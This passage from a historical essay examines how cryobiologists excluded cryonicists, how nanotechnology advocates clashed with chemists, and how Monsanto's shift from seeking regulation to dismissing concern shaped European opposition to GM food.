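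Federal policy has moved furthest, helped lately by forecasts of how much electricity data centres will need. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which instructed the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC, unlike the AEC, has no duty to promote reactors. But its staff must now review designs that few people have ever operated, on a deadline set by a government that says it wants many more reactors. In 1956 the AEC's commissioners also had a date for the groundbreaking before they had an answer from their safety experts.

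## Cryonics, with molecular nanotechnology as a second instance

Cryonics has always been tiny compared with nuclear power. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) cites an estimate that only 250 people were preserved in about fifty years. Few legislators have given the practice much thought. The opposition came from scientists in cryobiology, the nearest established field, who voted in 1982 to let their professional society exclude anyone who promoted freezing the dead. Muehlhauser suggested that cryonicists partly provoked this by seeking public attention before they had done much science.

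### The practice and the science

After a customer is declared legally dead, a cryonics team cools the body, replaces much of the blood with chemicals that limit freezing damage, and stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Some customers have only the head preserved. Nobody knows how to revive a person, or any whole mammal, from that state. Customers hope future doctors will be able to repair the freezing damage as well as whatever killed them.

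Cryobiology, the study of what low temperatures do to living things, has had practical successes with small ones. Doctors achieved the first pregnancy from frozen sperm in 1953 and the first from frozen eggs in 1986, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

Larger tissues are harder, for reasons that the cryobiologist Peter Mazur set out in a 1984 review. A few degrees below −5°C, ice forms in the fluid around the cells while the cells themselves stay liquid. Water then flows out of the cells and joins the ice. A cell that cools slowly loses its water and shrivels without freezing inside, but if a cell cools too fast, the water freezes before it can leave, which usually kills the cell. A human body cools slowly enough to avoid most of this internal ice, but drying out and the ice between the cells also do damage.

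Vitrification avoids ice altogether by using so much protective chemical that the tissue sets like glass. But the chemicals are toxic, and large organs can crack because their parts cool at different rates, as *About Cryonics* explains.

A surgeon who wants to store kidneys for transplant therefore needs much the same technology as someone who hopes to be revived in 200 years. Cryobiologists were the obvious people for cryonicists to ask for help, and at first some did help.

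### Advice and grants

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, started the cryonics movement with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He had sent the manuscript to cryobiologists for review about a year earlier. The main history of what followed is *Cold War* (Darwin 1991). Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who calls himself one of the war's "generals" and warns readers about his prejudices. He quotes letters and minutes at length but also relies on private conversations and unnamed informants.

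Cryobiologists disagreed about Ettinger's book, but few seem to have been outraged. In July 1968, the Cryonics Society of New York unexpectedly got its first patient, and its secretary telephoned Arthur Rowe, a cryobiologist, to ask which protective chemicals to use and at what temperature. The secretary recalled that Rowe was friendly and gave plenty of practical advice. Rowe later edited the journal *Cryobiology* and became known for saying that believing in cryonics was like believing you could turn hamburger back into a cow.

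John Baust, a future president of the Society for Cryobiology, accepted grants from two Texas millionaires for research related to cryonics. Armand Karow had a grant from the New York group for his work on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter for nearly two years. As late as March 1969, five cryobiologists sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council.

This goodwill did not last. Darwin reports that by early 1970 colleagues had pressed all five to resign. They scolded Karow for naming the New York group as a funder of his research. Karow believed he had lost a place on the journal's editorial board because of the connection, and told Darwin that he had "learned his lesson."

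Cryonics societies then failed to keep bodies cold, the one thing they could already do. The New York society collapsed in 1974. In 1979 nine abandoned bodies turned up, thawed and decomposed, in a vault that the Cryonics Society of California had kept at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, calls the discovery the most significant event in the history of cryonics.

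### A boycott, a letter and some slides

In his history, Darwin says that Harold Meryman, then president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened the company that built storage vessels for whole bodies with a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. Meryman allegedly also threatened to refuse its advertisements and end its membership of the Society. Darwin says that the company complied and that for nearly a decade no cryonics group could buy reliable equipment. This is the most serious accusation in his history and the hardest to check, because his source was a manager at the company who asked to remain anonymous.

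The evidence for the next episode is much better because the letter survives. In April 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers about "this gruesome practice, or rather cult," and asked for an investigation that would stop it. He argued that soon after death, small sacs in the cells called lysosomes burst and release enzymes that digest the cell. Cryonicists found the letter ten years later through a freedom of information request. Darwin answered it with a 1972 experiment on poisoned human liver cells, in which most lysosomes were still intact after four hours. This fairly corrects Persidsky's overconfident claim, but intact lysosomes don't show that a patient could be revived.

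In June 1981 Darwin went to the Society's annual meeting in St. Louis. Jerome Sherman, who was chairing a session on preserving sperm and eggs, announced that a cryonicist was present and invited him to speak. Darwin fetched his slides and showed about 15 people how his group performed surgery and administered protective chemicals. Half a dozen stayed for nearly an hour to ask questions. But a rumour spread that he had shown pictures of heads being cut off, which he denies, and officers of the Society worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room. A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics told Darwin that this talk set off the formal campaign to exclude cryonicists. Two unfriendly cryobiologists he asked could not say what had caused it.

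### The 1982 bylaw

Meryman circulated a draft policy on "cadaver freezing" less than three months after the St. Louis meeting. The blogger ciphergoth (2010) collected this draft, three others and the final text in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*. All of them came from the website of Alcor, a large American cryonics organisation, so one side of the dispute chose which documents to preserve.

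The drafts were harsher than the statement the members approved. In his, Meryman wrote that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on freezing, with the implication that they might be revived, "borders more on fraud than either faith or science." David Pegg, a British specialist in preserving organs, wrote in a March 1982 revision that anyone could choose freezing over burial as a matter of personal belief. But some groups stated or strongly implied that the corpse might one day live again, and he argued that scientists could judge that claim. He put the chance at "infinitesimally low" and called freezing for hire unfounded optimism at best and fraud at worst.

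Three weeks later Darwin wrote to Meryman, warning of legal action if the Society kept alleging fraud. In its final statement, the Society dropped the word "fraud," called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science," and said that people's choices about their own remains were not its concern.

The accompanying bylaw allowed the Society's governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone who engaged in or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation." Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist and Society member, objected that too few directors were present to pass it at the 1982 annual meeting, so the Society held a postal ballot. About 46% of its roughly 395 members voted. Of those, 93% (around 170 people) supported the statement and 92% supported the new bylaws. The clause took effect on September 15, 1982, and remains in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws*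 (1995).

Governors also used their influence over publications. In 1985 the Society let cryonicists present research on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, then voted ten to none, with one abstention, to keep the abstracts out of its journal. According to the minutes, the reason was harm to the Society. Darwin says that the papers had nothing to do with cryonics, that two of the Society's officers had defended them, and that the researchers had agreed to those officers' request to omit their affiliation. He also reports that Baust, who had once taken cryonics money, compared publishing such work to publishing the experiments of the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele.

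Within a year Mazur, one of the governors, wrote to the Society's lawyer to ask how it could keep out the "body-freezers" without being sued. He said their presence would damage a legitimate field and the careers of people in it, and that members might leave. He was concerned about the lack of scientific validity in what they did, the effects of media attention, and the fact that they charged their clients. He was much less troubled by colleagues who held the same beliefs in private and otherwise behaved as proper cryobiologists.

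This letter is the best evidence of motive in the affair, because Mazur was writing in confidence to a lawyer and had little reason to disguise his motives. He did think cryonics was bad science, but he wanted the lawyer's help in keeping cryobiologists from being publicly associated with cryonicists. The letter is a very clear example of what sociologists call boundary work.

The Society removed the clause in December 2017, after 35 years, and announced the new bylaws the following month. Alcor (2018) celebrated the removal in its magazine, though the governors kept their general power to exclude people for misrepresenting cryobiology. The Society's scientific judgement had barely changed, although it now used the perhaps friendlier word "hope" instead of "faith". In a position statement later in 2018, it said that storing a body, head or brain after death was "an act of speculation or hope,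 not science," and outside its purview.

### Muehlhauser's hypothesis

While working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser studied how young fields grow, partly to find lessons for research on the risks of AI. He thought cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had both grown unusually slowly and might have made the same mistakes. His account of cryonics has since come up in debates about whether AI safety should become a mass movement.

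Muehlhauser wrote that advocates of both fields aimed books and interviews at a wide audience before they had done much technical work. The publicity irritated established scientists, who felt that something with no compelling evidence was getting more attention than their research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention was bringing in a lot of money. Advocates made matters worse by speaking dismissively of the established field. Scientists responded with boundary work, which cut the advocates off from the people and grants they most needed.

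Muehlhauser called his account a set of rough impressions and said he was "very uncertain" that any of these factors had made much difference. He acknowledged that the fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Most of his evidence for the boundary work came from Darwin, whom he described as possibly biased.

Some of the record supports him. Mazur named media attention as a reason for keeping cryonicists out. In 1989 Pegg complained to a BBC presenter that the media ignored his serious work in favour of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers." People who wanted to know about cryonics often telephoned the Society for Cryobiology by mistake, and its members had to keep explaining that they were a different group. Cryobiology was a young field, short of money, and still had to establish its own reputation.

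The evidence for the part about disparagement is weaker. Darwin says that cryonicists answered their critics mildly and never attacked them personally from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, and that they turned aggressive only in the mid-1980s, after the Society had shut them out. By his account, the exclusion caused their contempt for cryobiologists. Darwin is not a neutral judge of his own side's conduct, and his article contains plenty of that later contempt, including his guess that fewer than three in a hundred cryobiologists could describe what freezing does to a whole organ. He also threatened to sue five months before the bylaw took effect. Still, as far as anyone has shown, cryonicists were being polite when Karow and the other advisers first came under pressure.

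The claim about doing the science first also has a problem. The event that supposedly provoked the bylaw was a technical talk to specialists, given at a scientist's invitation, and the papers the Society suppressed in 1985 reported laboratory work. By then, technical competence seems to have made cryonicists more alarming, since outsiders would find it harder to tell them apart from cryobiologists. Muehlhauser could reply that the technical work came 15 years too late, after popular books and television had already settled how people saw cryonicists. That may be right, but then the advice to start with technical work is only useful to a field the public doesn't yet know about.

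### Other causes of the exclusion

Several other things could have turned cryobiologists against cryonics, and their dates help to sort them out.

| Possible cause | When it began | Early enough for the pressure on advisers, 1969–70? | Early enough for the 1982 bylaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular promotion | 1963–64 | Yes | Yes |
| Freezing people | 1967 | Yes | Yes |
| Failed storage | 1974, 1979 | No | Yes |
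| Aggressive replies to critics | Mid-1980s, by Darwin's account | No | No |

The failed storage at Chatsworth cannot have started the quarrel, but it may have hardened it. Persidsky wrote to the California regulator the year after the failure was discovered, and the Society acted soon after that. Darwin's summary of the causes omits the scandal, which is striking in a history by a cryonicist. But none of the drafts collected by ciphergoth mentions thawed bodies either. Their objections are to the science and the money.

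Nearly every document mentions money. When the Society voted in 1982, Alcor required at least $100,000 to preserve a whole body and $35,000 for a head. A scientist who believed that the chance of revival was practically zero would naturally see this as taking large sums from the dying and the bereaved. The policy's drafters objected specifically to the promise implied by the sale. In that sense promotion did contribute to the exclusion, and their objection is stronger evidence of this than the irritation over publicity, because they stated it at the time. But they were objecting to a promise used to sell preservation. Some of them had wished Ettinger well in 1964, when he promised far more but was selling only a book.

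Several cryobiologists told cryonicists directly that they would drop their objections if the cryonicists would "just stop freezing people" and pay for basic research on suspended animation. Although such an offer is easy to make when nobody will accept it, Darwin's own comparison suggests that it may have been sincere. In the 1970s, people with spinal injuries founded groups to find a cure for paralysis, and researchers gladly took their money even though medical opinion held that spinal cords could not regenerate. Like the cryonicists, those groups made a speculative promise in public, but they didn't ask anyone to act on it before the research was done.

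Ettinger and the former secretary of the New York group believed that cryobiologists would have supported cryonics, or at least kept quiet, if it had grown rich enough to fund their laboratories. Sherman did offer the cryonicists a research proposal in 1974, but they turned it down because they could not afford it. If Ettinger was right, lack of money was also a cause of the cryobiologists' opposition, and more successful promotion might have reduced it.

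A few scientists disliked the goal itself. In 1978 a cryonicist proposed a national institute to work toward human suspended animation. Meryman replied that he found the idea "deeply disturbing" and feared that the result would be impossible to control and would do society more harm than good. The proposal's ambition alarmed him because he thought it might succeed. He later wrote the first drafts of the Society's policy.

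Stephen Bridge, a former president of Alcor, had a different complaint about promotion. In *Has Cryonics Taken the Wrong Path?* (2006), he argues that early advocates' talk of immortality, space travel and superhuman bodies obscured the idea of cryonics as a form of emergency medicine. One advocate liked to tell people at parties about making ten thousand copies of himself and sending them across the galaxy. Some guests moved closer, and about as many went into another room. Bridge also blames himself and others for measuring success by membership when they should have been learning physiology and writing technical reports.

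Bridge compared this with a college friend who had helped to start an ambulance service in rural Indiana, when funeral homes still drove accident victims to hospital in hearses. The friend didn't promote a philosophy along with the service, and the idea spread across the country. But ambulance crews also had living patients within a week, whereas cryonics may have none for a century. A medical student told Bridge, "I just can't get excited about patients who don't talk back." Bridge admitted that the futurist talk had attracted him in the first place, so a movement without it might have offended fewer doctors but might also have failed to attract its founders.

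### What the law did

The Society excluded cryonicists but never asked for a ban on cryonics. In its 1982 statement, it said people could do as they liked with their remains. Legal trouble for cryonics came separately, mostly from the rules about dead bodies.

In California, officials refused to issue death certificates and burial permits for people whom Alcor had frozen, which left relatives unable to settle estates. When Alcor sued in 1988, a state spokesman said that the law did not authorise facilities like Alcor's to store human remains (Los Angeles Times, *Cryonic Suit Filed Against the State*). Judge Aurelio Munoz ruled for Alcor in October 1990. He said that people may dispose of their bodies as they wish, and that a state which wants to regulate cryonics must first set up a licensing system (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Alcor's president, Carlos Mondragon, predicted that business would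 "skyrocket." His *Big California Legal Victory Affirming the Right to Be Cryopreserved* (1990) put the cost of the case at more than $100,000. The state appealed and lost (*Alcor Life Extension Foundation, Inc. v. Mitchell*, California Court of Appeal, 1992). By early 1993 Alcor was trying to recover its legal fees, according to its magazine, Cryonics (1993).

Nothing in this dispute suggests that promotion was the cause. The officials had forms to fill in and no category for the body of someone who hoped to be revived. Persidsky's letter had gone to a different agency eight years before the suit, and no one has shown that it influenced the health department.

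Another Californian, Thomas Donaldson, had a brain tumour and asked the courts for a right to be frozen before it killed him. Reason's *Chilling Effect* (1991) reports that he lost in the trial court. The judge said that granting the request would be "a giant step" from existing case law, and that cryonicists would have to ask the legislature for an exemption from the laws against killing, which predate cryonics.

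The same is true in France, where the law permits only burial or cremation. In 2006 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, refused to let one couple's children keep their parents frozen at the family's château. French funeral law had recognised both methods long before Ettinger wrote his book, so his promotion of cryonics cannot explain why the law does not permit freezing.

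British Columbia is the only place known to have legislated against cryonics by name. Its ban dates from 1990 and is now in section 14 of the province's *Cremation, Interment and Funeral Services Act* (2004), which was still in force in July 2026. It forbids selling or offering an arrangement for preserving human remains "on the expectation of the resuscitation of human remains at a future time," but people in the province may still be frozen.

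No one seems to know why the legislature passed this law, so it isn't a strong case for the charge against promoters, even though it looks aimed at overpromising. Canadian cryonicists made calls for years and never got a clear answer. The head of their national society told Vice that the law "just sort of appeared," and that nobody had spoken for or against it.

Keegan Macintosh and a local group, the Lifespan Society, challenged the ban in court in 2015. According to Macintosh and Wong's *Relief Against British Columbia Anti-Cryonics Law*, the government replied that the law applied only to sellers who presented revival as likely or otherwise raised high expectations. A judge declined to rule because nobody had yet broken the law, so the group bought an emergency response kit and signed a contract with Macintosh. Days before the trial in June 2018, the regulator wrote that it did not intend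 to prosecute. It noted that Macintosh understood the science and the odds, that very few people were interested, and that nobody seemed to be targeting the vulnerable. The regulator had accepted modest claims made to an informed customer, but its letter leaves it free to change its mind if the market grows.

Later calls for regulation have mostly followed complaints about how cryonicists treated particular bodies. In 2004, after press reports alleged that Alcor had mishandled the remains of the baseball player Ted Williams, an Arizona legislator proposed putting it under the state's funeral board, but then dropped the bill. In 2016 an English judge, Peter Jackson, let the mother of a dying 14-year-old girl arrange for her daughter to be frozen. The hospital afterwards described the volunteers who came for the body as under-equipped and disorganised, and Jackson suggested that cryonics needed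 proper regulation. In 2018 a British cryonics group won a dispute over whether it could keep its charitable status, according to Cryonics (2018).

### Expert opinion now

Organ preservation has advanced, but it has not reached anything the size of a person. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota vitrified rat kidneys, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, and the rats survived on them. A human brain is roughly a thousand times heavier than a rat's kidney.

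Some experts give cryonics better odds than the Society's old drafts did. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who advocates brain preservation, cites surveys of neuroscientists and doctors. The median neuroscientist put the chance that a well-preserved brain could still hold its memories at 40%, and the median doctor put the chance of eventual revival at 25%. These figures come through the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, and specialists who answer such a survey may be more sympathetic than those who ignore it. The 40% estimate also applies only to a well-preserved brain, and a team that reaches a patient hours after death may not have one to store. Even so, the surveys suggest that the profession does not regard the whole idea as fraud.

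Researchers from several disciplines have also openly supported cryonics by signing Biostasis' *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics*, which calls the practice legitimate and based on science. Science-Based Medicine's sceptical article *Cold reality versus the wishful thinking of cryonics* compares the movement to a religion.

CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, written by an anthropologist around 2016, attributes little of cryonics' improved standing to laboratory results. Its explanation is that cryonics was associated with other futurist projects, such as private space travel and research on ageing, which became respectable once Silicon Valley money arrived. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both support cryonics and talk freely about defeating death. Bridge thought such grand talk had driven doctors away, but in this case it seems to have helped,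 presumably because of who was talking.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide public. Drexler imagined "assemblers," tiny machines that would bond atoms together a few at a time and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. The book had a chapter on cryonics, and cryonicists were among its first enthusiasts because such machines might repair frozen cells.

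It also warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo." Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to advance the technology and prepare people for it, so the same small community was both promoting the technology and warning about it. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine and proposed giving up some kinds of research.

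Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that the machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machinery that builds molecules precisely. When *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between them in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children." The accusation is direct evidence that the warning gave offence, though Smalley also had a serious technical objection.

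President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main US funding programme, in January 2000, and President George W. Bush signed a law in December 2003 that made it permanent. Muehlhauser writes that the programme largely excluded Drexler, but he wrongly says that Bush created it in 2003. It already favoured chemistry and materials science before Smalley attacked assemblers in print, so his public quarrel with Drexler cannot have caused that choice, though it may have helped to keep assemblers out of the 2003 law. A simpler explanation for the choice is that chemists had experiments ready to fund and nobody knew how to build an assembler.

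The order of Drexler's work fits Muehlhauser's hypothesis. His technical book, *Nanosystems*, appeared in 1992, six years after his popular one, and did not win over the chemists. But the winners also made bold claims. In 1999 Smalley, who had cancer, urged Congress to fund nanotechnology and said he was confident that it would make his type of cancer a thing of the past.

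## Genetically modified food: from seeking regulation to dismissing concern

In the 1980s Monsanto, the American company that led the development of genetically modified crops, asked the US government to regulate it and planned to bring in its critics as advisers. New managers abandoned this approach in the early 1990s, and by the summer of 1999 European governments had stopped approving GM crops. Several former Monsanto executives blame the new approach for what followed. They are probably right that refusing tests and labels gave opponents their best argument. The more popular explanation, that Monsanto's advertising turned Europe against GM food, does not fit the timing well.

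Genetic engineers began by restricting their own research. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments because they might create dangerous microbes, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, ended the halt and wrote safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of its research grants. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, recounts that the guidelines became looser as evidence came in, until they placed few limits on research. Researchers had found that adding a gene usually weakened bacteria, so ordinary bacteria crowded them out. Drug companies then developed hundreds of medicines using recombinant DNA, with little public resistance. Seed and chemical companies expected more resistance to genetically modified food.

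### A company that wanted rules

The fullest account of Monsanto's strategy is *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a New York Times investigation based on company records, court documents and interviews. In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked for federal rules on GM food. They thought rules would reassure a nervous public, even though the Reagan administration was cutting regulation wherever it could and the company had no GM products to sell yet. At an early meeting the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had doubted that his agency should regulate field trials at all. Monsanto's people persuaded him by mentioning the congressional hearings that might follow.

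A Monsanto draft plan dated October 13, 1986 listed the obstacles the company expected, including organised environmental groups, opportunistic politicians and ethical questions about tinkering with genes. It proposed making consumer and environmental groups regular advisers to the company. Earle Harbison, Monsanto's president, thought that winning people over would take at least ten years. Monsanto was still promoting the technology when it consulted its critics, since its purpose was to get the foods to market. Under the same draft, it would also seek endorsements of biotechnology in both parties' 1988 platforms. But its executives considered some worries reasonable, including new allergens, unknown toxins and harm to the environment.

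For Monsanto's first biotechnology product, these cautious managers chose a growth hormone, made by GM bacteria, that makes cows give more milk. Harbison later called the choice a mistake. Some executives had objected strongly because children drink milk, and others had preferred a hormone that would produce leaner pigs, but the cow hormone was nearer to completion. Family farmers, who feared that extra milk would push prices down, joined the activist Jeremy Rifkin in a national campaign against it. Some supermarket chains rejected the idea, and several dairy states moved to ban the hormone.

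Regulation did not always reassure people either. In 1987 another company sprayed fields in California with bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. The EPA's guidelines classed frost as a pest and the bacteria as a pesticide, so the scientists had to wear protective suits and respirators. Photographs of them in this gear alarmed people around the world.

Both episodes happened while Monsanto was still asking for regulation and trying to win over its opponents, so this conciliatory approach did not prevent them. Much of what we know about the approach also comes from the people who ran it, who had reason to blame their successors.

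### The policy of May 1992

Robert Shapiro, who had run Monsanto's sweetener business, became head of its agricultural division in 1990 and soon oversaw biotechnology. He believed that GM crops would help change the world and wanted to sell them quickly. Will Carpenter, who had led the old strategy group, warned him that abandoning an approach that had worked was risky. By Carpenter's account, Shapiro ignored the groups that Monsanto had been courting, "almost insulted them," and used his political capital to deal directly with the government.

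On May 26, 1992, Vice President Dan Quayle announced a new federal policy on GM food. He promised that biotech products would receive the same oversight as others "instead of being hampered by unnecessary regulation." Companies would not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a GM food, and they could decide whether to test it. The government ruled out compulsory labels because a label might suggest a reason to worry.

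Some FDA scientists disagreed. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote in a memo that the industry kept dismissing unintended effects without data to support its position. The director of the agency's veterinary centre wanted tests and a government review of every GM food before it went on sale. Six years earlier, Monsanto executives had thought such concerns reasonable.

Rifkin told the New York Times that this "was the turning point." He had been fighting biotechnology in the courts since 1983 without much of a following. He then called for a global moratorium and told small activist groups abroad that the United States would let companies sell GM food without tests or labels. Dozens of groups in more than 30 countries supported him. He said that if the FDA had required tests and labels, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition."

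Rifkin may have made the story neater in retrospect, but part of it does not depend on his memory. In late 1998 campaigners told charitable foundations about the voluntary policy when asking for money, and the foundations were concerned enough to give several million dollars. The handful of groups that had lobbied the FDA with Rifkin in 1992 eventually grew to 54.

He and the foundations objected to the missing tests and labels, not to excessive promises. Some seed executives came to agree with them about labels. Thomas Urban, the retired head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said that Monsanto should have insisted on labelling. Roger Salquist, whose company Calgene sold the first GM tomato, asked, "How could you argue against labeling?" This suggests that the removal of safeguards and choice provoked the opposition. But promotion contributed to that removal. Quayle dropped the requirements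 based on the industry's message that science had settled the safety question. Companies that believed this message had little reason to offer labels, and people who asked for them heard that there was nothing to worry about.

The policy did not lead to restriction in the United States. By 1999 GM varieties made up half of the American soybean crop and more than a third of the corn. Congress did not require food companies to disclose GM ingredients until 2016.

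### Soybeans without labels

European shoppers first had reason to notice GM food in the autumn of 1996, when soybeans from the new American harvest arrived. About 5% of the American soy acreage that year was planted with Monsanto's Roundup Ready beans, which survive the company's weedkiller, Roundup. By 1997 the share was 15%. Farmers and processors mixed these beans with the rest because separating them would have cost more, and soya went into about 60% of processed food. *Focus* (Arthur, 1998), an article in the Independent, describes how Greenpeace protested against the first shipments and few people took any notice. British supermarkets later agreed to print on their packages that a food "might contain" GM ingredients, and these labels appeared in 1998.

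A label like that warns shoppers without giving them much choice. Managers at one of Britain's largest food retailers complained that they had effectively "not been given a choice" about stocking GM products. Another thought starting with a commodity crop was a public-relations disaster, because shoppers would feel that they had to put up with it. The claim that nobody could separate the beans was doubtful. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, said its suppliers of traditional soya in Brazil and Canada would meet any demand.

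Sales of one product suggest that British shoppers had not already made up their minds about GM food. From 1996, Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a tomato purée that was labelled as genetically modified and cost less than ordinary purée. It sold well until opposition grew, and the supermarkets withdrew it in 1999. The low price makes the case hard to interpret, since bargain hunters may not read labels closely. Still, shoppers had a choice and could see what they gained from the GM purée.

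### The 1998 advertisements

In June 1998 Monsanto began a three-month, £1 million campaign in the British press. The tone was unusually open for a company's advertising. One advertisement called food biotechnology a matter of opinions and said that people should hear them all. According to Marketing Week's *Monsanto warns of high prices for 'natural' foods*, the company also invited readers to contact organisations that opposed it. In Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public*, an industry source had explained that Monsanto was advertising because it expected GM food to be labelled and feared that the labels would alarm people who had heard nothing about it.

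Prince Charles took up the invitation to debate, writing in the Daily Telegraph that nobody knew the long-term consequences for health or the environment. The columnist George Monbiot was delighted, and observed in *counter spun* (1998) that Monsanto now had the public debate it had claimed to want and did not seem to like it.

That autumn Greenpeace obtained confidential reports that the American pollster Stan Greenberg had apparently written for Monsanto. BioWorld published some of the British figures.

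| Share of the British public | October 1997 | May 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought GM food unacceptable | 38% | Not reported | 51% |
| Felt negative about the term "genetic modification" | 36% | 44% | 50% |

Arthur wrote that opposition to GM ingredients rose from 44% before the advertising campaign to 51% afterwards. Press reports differed on the starting figure, and FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gave 35% for the previous year. Many people have read these numbers as proof that the campaign backfired.

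The question about the term is the most useful here because it was asked just before the campaign. Negative feeling rose by eight points in the seven months before May and by six points in the next four months. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 49% by September, and it reached 50%. A one-point difference is well within the error of an ordinary poll. The advertisements clearly failed to stop negative feeling from rising, but we cannot tell from these figures whether they made it rise faster.

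In March 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed. A Canadian campaign group named it the "Terminator," and in May Monsanto offered $1.9 billion for the seed company. The technology did not exist yet, but opponents could now say that Monsanto wanted to stop poor farmers from saving their seed. In the New Yorker article *The Pharmageddon Riddle*, Specter (2000) treats the patent as the moment when a weak opposition became strong. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised never to use the technology, and the purchase later fell through.

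Monsanto aimed its campaign at a minority of British voters. edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* reports that the target was the "upper socio-economic segment" of society. The campaign may have worked on this audience. Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the social elite, and 70% of the members of parliament he surveyed reacted positively to GM foods. Arthur thought that the campaign drew everyone else's attention to GM food already on the shelves and attached Monsanto's name to it. This would partly be attitude activation, though attitudes were also getting worse at the time.

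The advertisements did exaggerate in places. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Annual Report 1999* lists 81 complaints about them, making Monsanto the year's seventh most complained-about advertiser. In August 1999 the authority upheld four of the objections and rejected nine. In its reply, Monsanto (1999) admitted that early versions may have implied that more than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes, when that number covered all its GM products together. It had also claimed 20 years of safety testing but could show evidence for only 16. Another advertisement quoted academics accurately but did not make clear that experts were divided. The authority accepted Monsanto's evidence on environmental benefits.

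These are fairly ordinary faults, and the final ruling came too late to influence the European governments that halted approvals in June. However, a harsher leaked draft had appeared in the Observer in February. According to *Monsanto's shameful record of false advertising*, the campaign site GMWatch's copy of the Observer article, the draft said that Monsanto had presented its own opinion "as accepted fact."

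In October 1999 Shapiro spoke by video to a Greenpeace conference in London. He said people had understandably seen his company's enthusiasm as "condescension or indeed arrogance," and that "too often we forgot to listen." No other promoter in these histories came as close to accepting the charge. But Shapiro did not fully believe it. That autumn he told Specter that the controversy had nothing to do with biotechnology and that Monsanto's opponents wanted power over anyone who tried to introduce a new technology. Apologizing for arrogance can also appeal to a company in trouble, because changing how it treats people is easier than changing a product they don't want.

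### A moratorium in all but name

The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops without ever passing a law against them. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reports that none had been approved since April 1998, two months before Monsanto's British campaign began. The campaign therefore fails the hoop test as a cause of the halt, and could at most have helped to prolong it.

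Environment ministers made the halt more or less official in June 1999, after more than 20 hours of talks in Luxembourg. They rejected a French and Greek request for a formal moratorium, but twelve governments then signed two declarations that had much the same effect. Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from the Danish parliament's Europe committee, reproduces them. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would try to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Seven others, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, said they intended to authorise no GM product until it was shown not to harm health or the environment.

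Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that it was "a de facto moratorium" but that ministers could not legally call it one (*Down To Earth's Moratorium on GMOS (1999)*). The two declarations referred to restoring public trust but did not mention Monsanto, its advertising or any broken promise.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* recounts that the EU categorically denied having a moratorium on approvals. The WTO panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was established. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications in dispute, and said that individual countries' bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe.

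By the time it reported in 2006, approvals had resumed. Laws adopted in 2003 required a label on food made from GM crops, even on refined oil with no modified DNA left in it. In May 2004 the European Commission (2004) allowed imports of sweetcorn from a GM maize called Bt11, on condition that the tins were labelled "genetically modified sweet maize." The Commission made the decision because national governments had failed to reach one in time. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) notes that Europe had been importing the same maize since 1998 for animal feed, oil and snacks, because the moratorium only affected new approvals.

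Five of the governments had asked for labelling rules before approvals, and approvals resumed once the rules were law. This is decent evidence that they meant what they said. But DW reported in 2004 that most European consumers still did not want GM food.

### Why Europe and not America

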